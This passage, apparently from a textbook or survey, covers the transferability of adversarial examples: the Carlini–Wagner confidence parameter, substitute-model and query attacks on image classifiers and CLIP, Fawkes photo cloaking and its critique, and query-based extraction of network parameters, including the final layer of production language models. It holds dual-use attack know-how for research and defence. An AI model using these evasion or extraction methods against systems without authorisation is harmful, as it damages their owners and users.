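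Carlini and Wagner tested the effect of κ with two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. As they raised κ from 0 to 20, the share of adversarial examples that transferred rose roughly linearly to nearly 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. A likely reason is that the distilled network's decision boundary is further away, since the direct L2 attack also needed perturbations about 25% longer on the distilled network. Its large logits cannot explain the difference, because transfer depends only on the label that network assigns.

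This experiment was an easy case, because the two networks solved the same simple task and each had half of a large training set. Chen and colleagues report a less favourable case in their comparison with ZOO. They trained a substitute on 150 images plus synthetic variations, used the same architecture as the target, and set κ to 20. The table gives success rates on the target model, with the mean L2 distance in brackets.

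| Test | Substitute and Carlini–Wagner attack | ZOO |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 33.3% (3.61) | 100% (1.50) |
| MNIST, targeted | 26.7% (5.27) | 98.9% (1.99) |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 25.3% (2.97) | 100% (0.200) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 5.3% (5.74) | 96.8% (0.399) |

A large κ therefore does not make up for a poor substitute. It made the perturbations more than twice as long as ZOO's on MNIST and over ten times as long on CIFAR-10, and most still failed. Targeted transfer is particularly difficult on CIFAR-10 because both models must assign a high score to the same wrong class as well as a low score to the correct one.

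### Transfer between current models

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, say that attacks based on a weighted sum transfer poorly, as other iterative attacks do. Their own experiment does the reverse of an ordinary attack, changing an image greatly while keeping its label. With changes of up to 80 levels per pixel, Inception v3 still recognised between 65% and 91% of the images, depending on the method, while three other ImageNet networks recognised fewer than 5%. The result shows that an optimised image can depend closely on one model, but it is weak evidence about ordinary attacks, since any network is likely to fail on an image that damaged.

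Substitutes are more reliable when the attacker can also query the target. One version of the ray-search attack takes gradients from substitute models as suggested directions, then uses label queries to measure how much each one helps. A misleading suggestion wastes some queries but receives little weight. The table gives results for untargeted attacks on CLIP, where an attack succeeds if the L2 distance is below a fixed threshold.

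| Substitutes | Mean distance, 2,000 queries | Mean distance, 10,000 queries | Success, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 24.0 | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 26.2 | 11.6 | 65.8% |
| ConViT | 20.8 | 10.6 | 69.1% |
| Both | 18.7 | 8.4 | 78.8% |

Gradients from ordinary image classifiers thus carry useful information about a model trained to match images with text. ConViT, a transformer like this version of CLIP, helped more than the convolutional ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that attacks using substitute models are much less effective when the substitute and the target have different architectures.

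The benefit of a substitute can also disappear as the search continues. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, using one substitute reduced the mean distance after 2,000 queries from 65.5 to 49.4. After 20,000 queries, the mean distance was slightly larger with the substitute (13.7) than without it (12.7). A substitute seems to help most in finding the right region quickly, and less in the final refinement, where small differences between its decision boundary and the target's matter more.

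### Protecting photographs with a substitute

Not everyone who perturbs an image wants to attack a system. Fawkes, a program by Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), alters photographs of a person before they go online, so that a company that collects them cannot train a working face recogniser for that person. The user has no access to the company's recogniser and relies on a substitute feature extractor Φ, which turns a face into a vector. The program chooses a photograph x_T of someone else and solves

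minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖₂ + λ · max(d(x, x + δ) − ρ, 0)

The distance d is based on structural similarity, and λ weights a hinge penalty that applies only when d exceeds the limit ρ. The altered photograph still looks like the user, but its features resemble those of the other person. A recogniser trained on such photographs learns to associate the user's name with the wrong features, and should fail to match later, unaltered photographs.

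Shan and colleagues reported protection rates above 95%, and above 80% when the company also had some unaltered photographs of the user. The protection always worked in their tests against commercial face-recognition services. These results depend on transfer from the substitute to a recogniser the user has never seen.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that the user is at a lasting disadvantage because the user alters a photograph once, while the company can keep it and try again with every later recogniser. They found that photographs altered to fool older recognisers did not fool newer ones. A company can also run Fawkes itself and train a recogniser on the altered photographs. The reported rates therefore apply to the recognisers of the time and do not guarantee lasting privacy.

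*Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) describes how people can protect themselves by perturbing their own inputs to correct a platform's harmful errors. They pool their queries to build a shared proxy model and compute the perturbations on it. In a CIFAR-100 experiment with 500 queries per user, a group of 37 did better than individuals using Square Attack. The proxy and the platform's model were both ResNet-18 networks, which makes the perturbations transfer more easily than they would to an unknown architecture.

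### Recovering the parameters themselves

Queries can sometimes reveal the parameters, which gives the attacker white-box access. In the small two-unit network, the gradient changes from (2, −1) to (4, −3) when the second unit switches on, and the difference, (2, −2), is proportional to that unit's weights, (−1, 1). Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, located such switching points to recover an MNIST network with 100,000 parameters, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computation. The method needs very precise outputs and becomes much harder as networks get deeper. In the best-known result for commercial models, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only the final layer of two small OpenAI language models, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20.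 An attacker can't backpropagate to the input with the final layer alone, because the gradient must also pass through all the layers before it.
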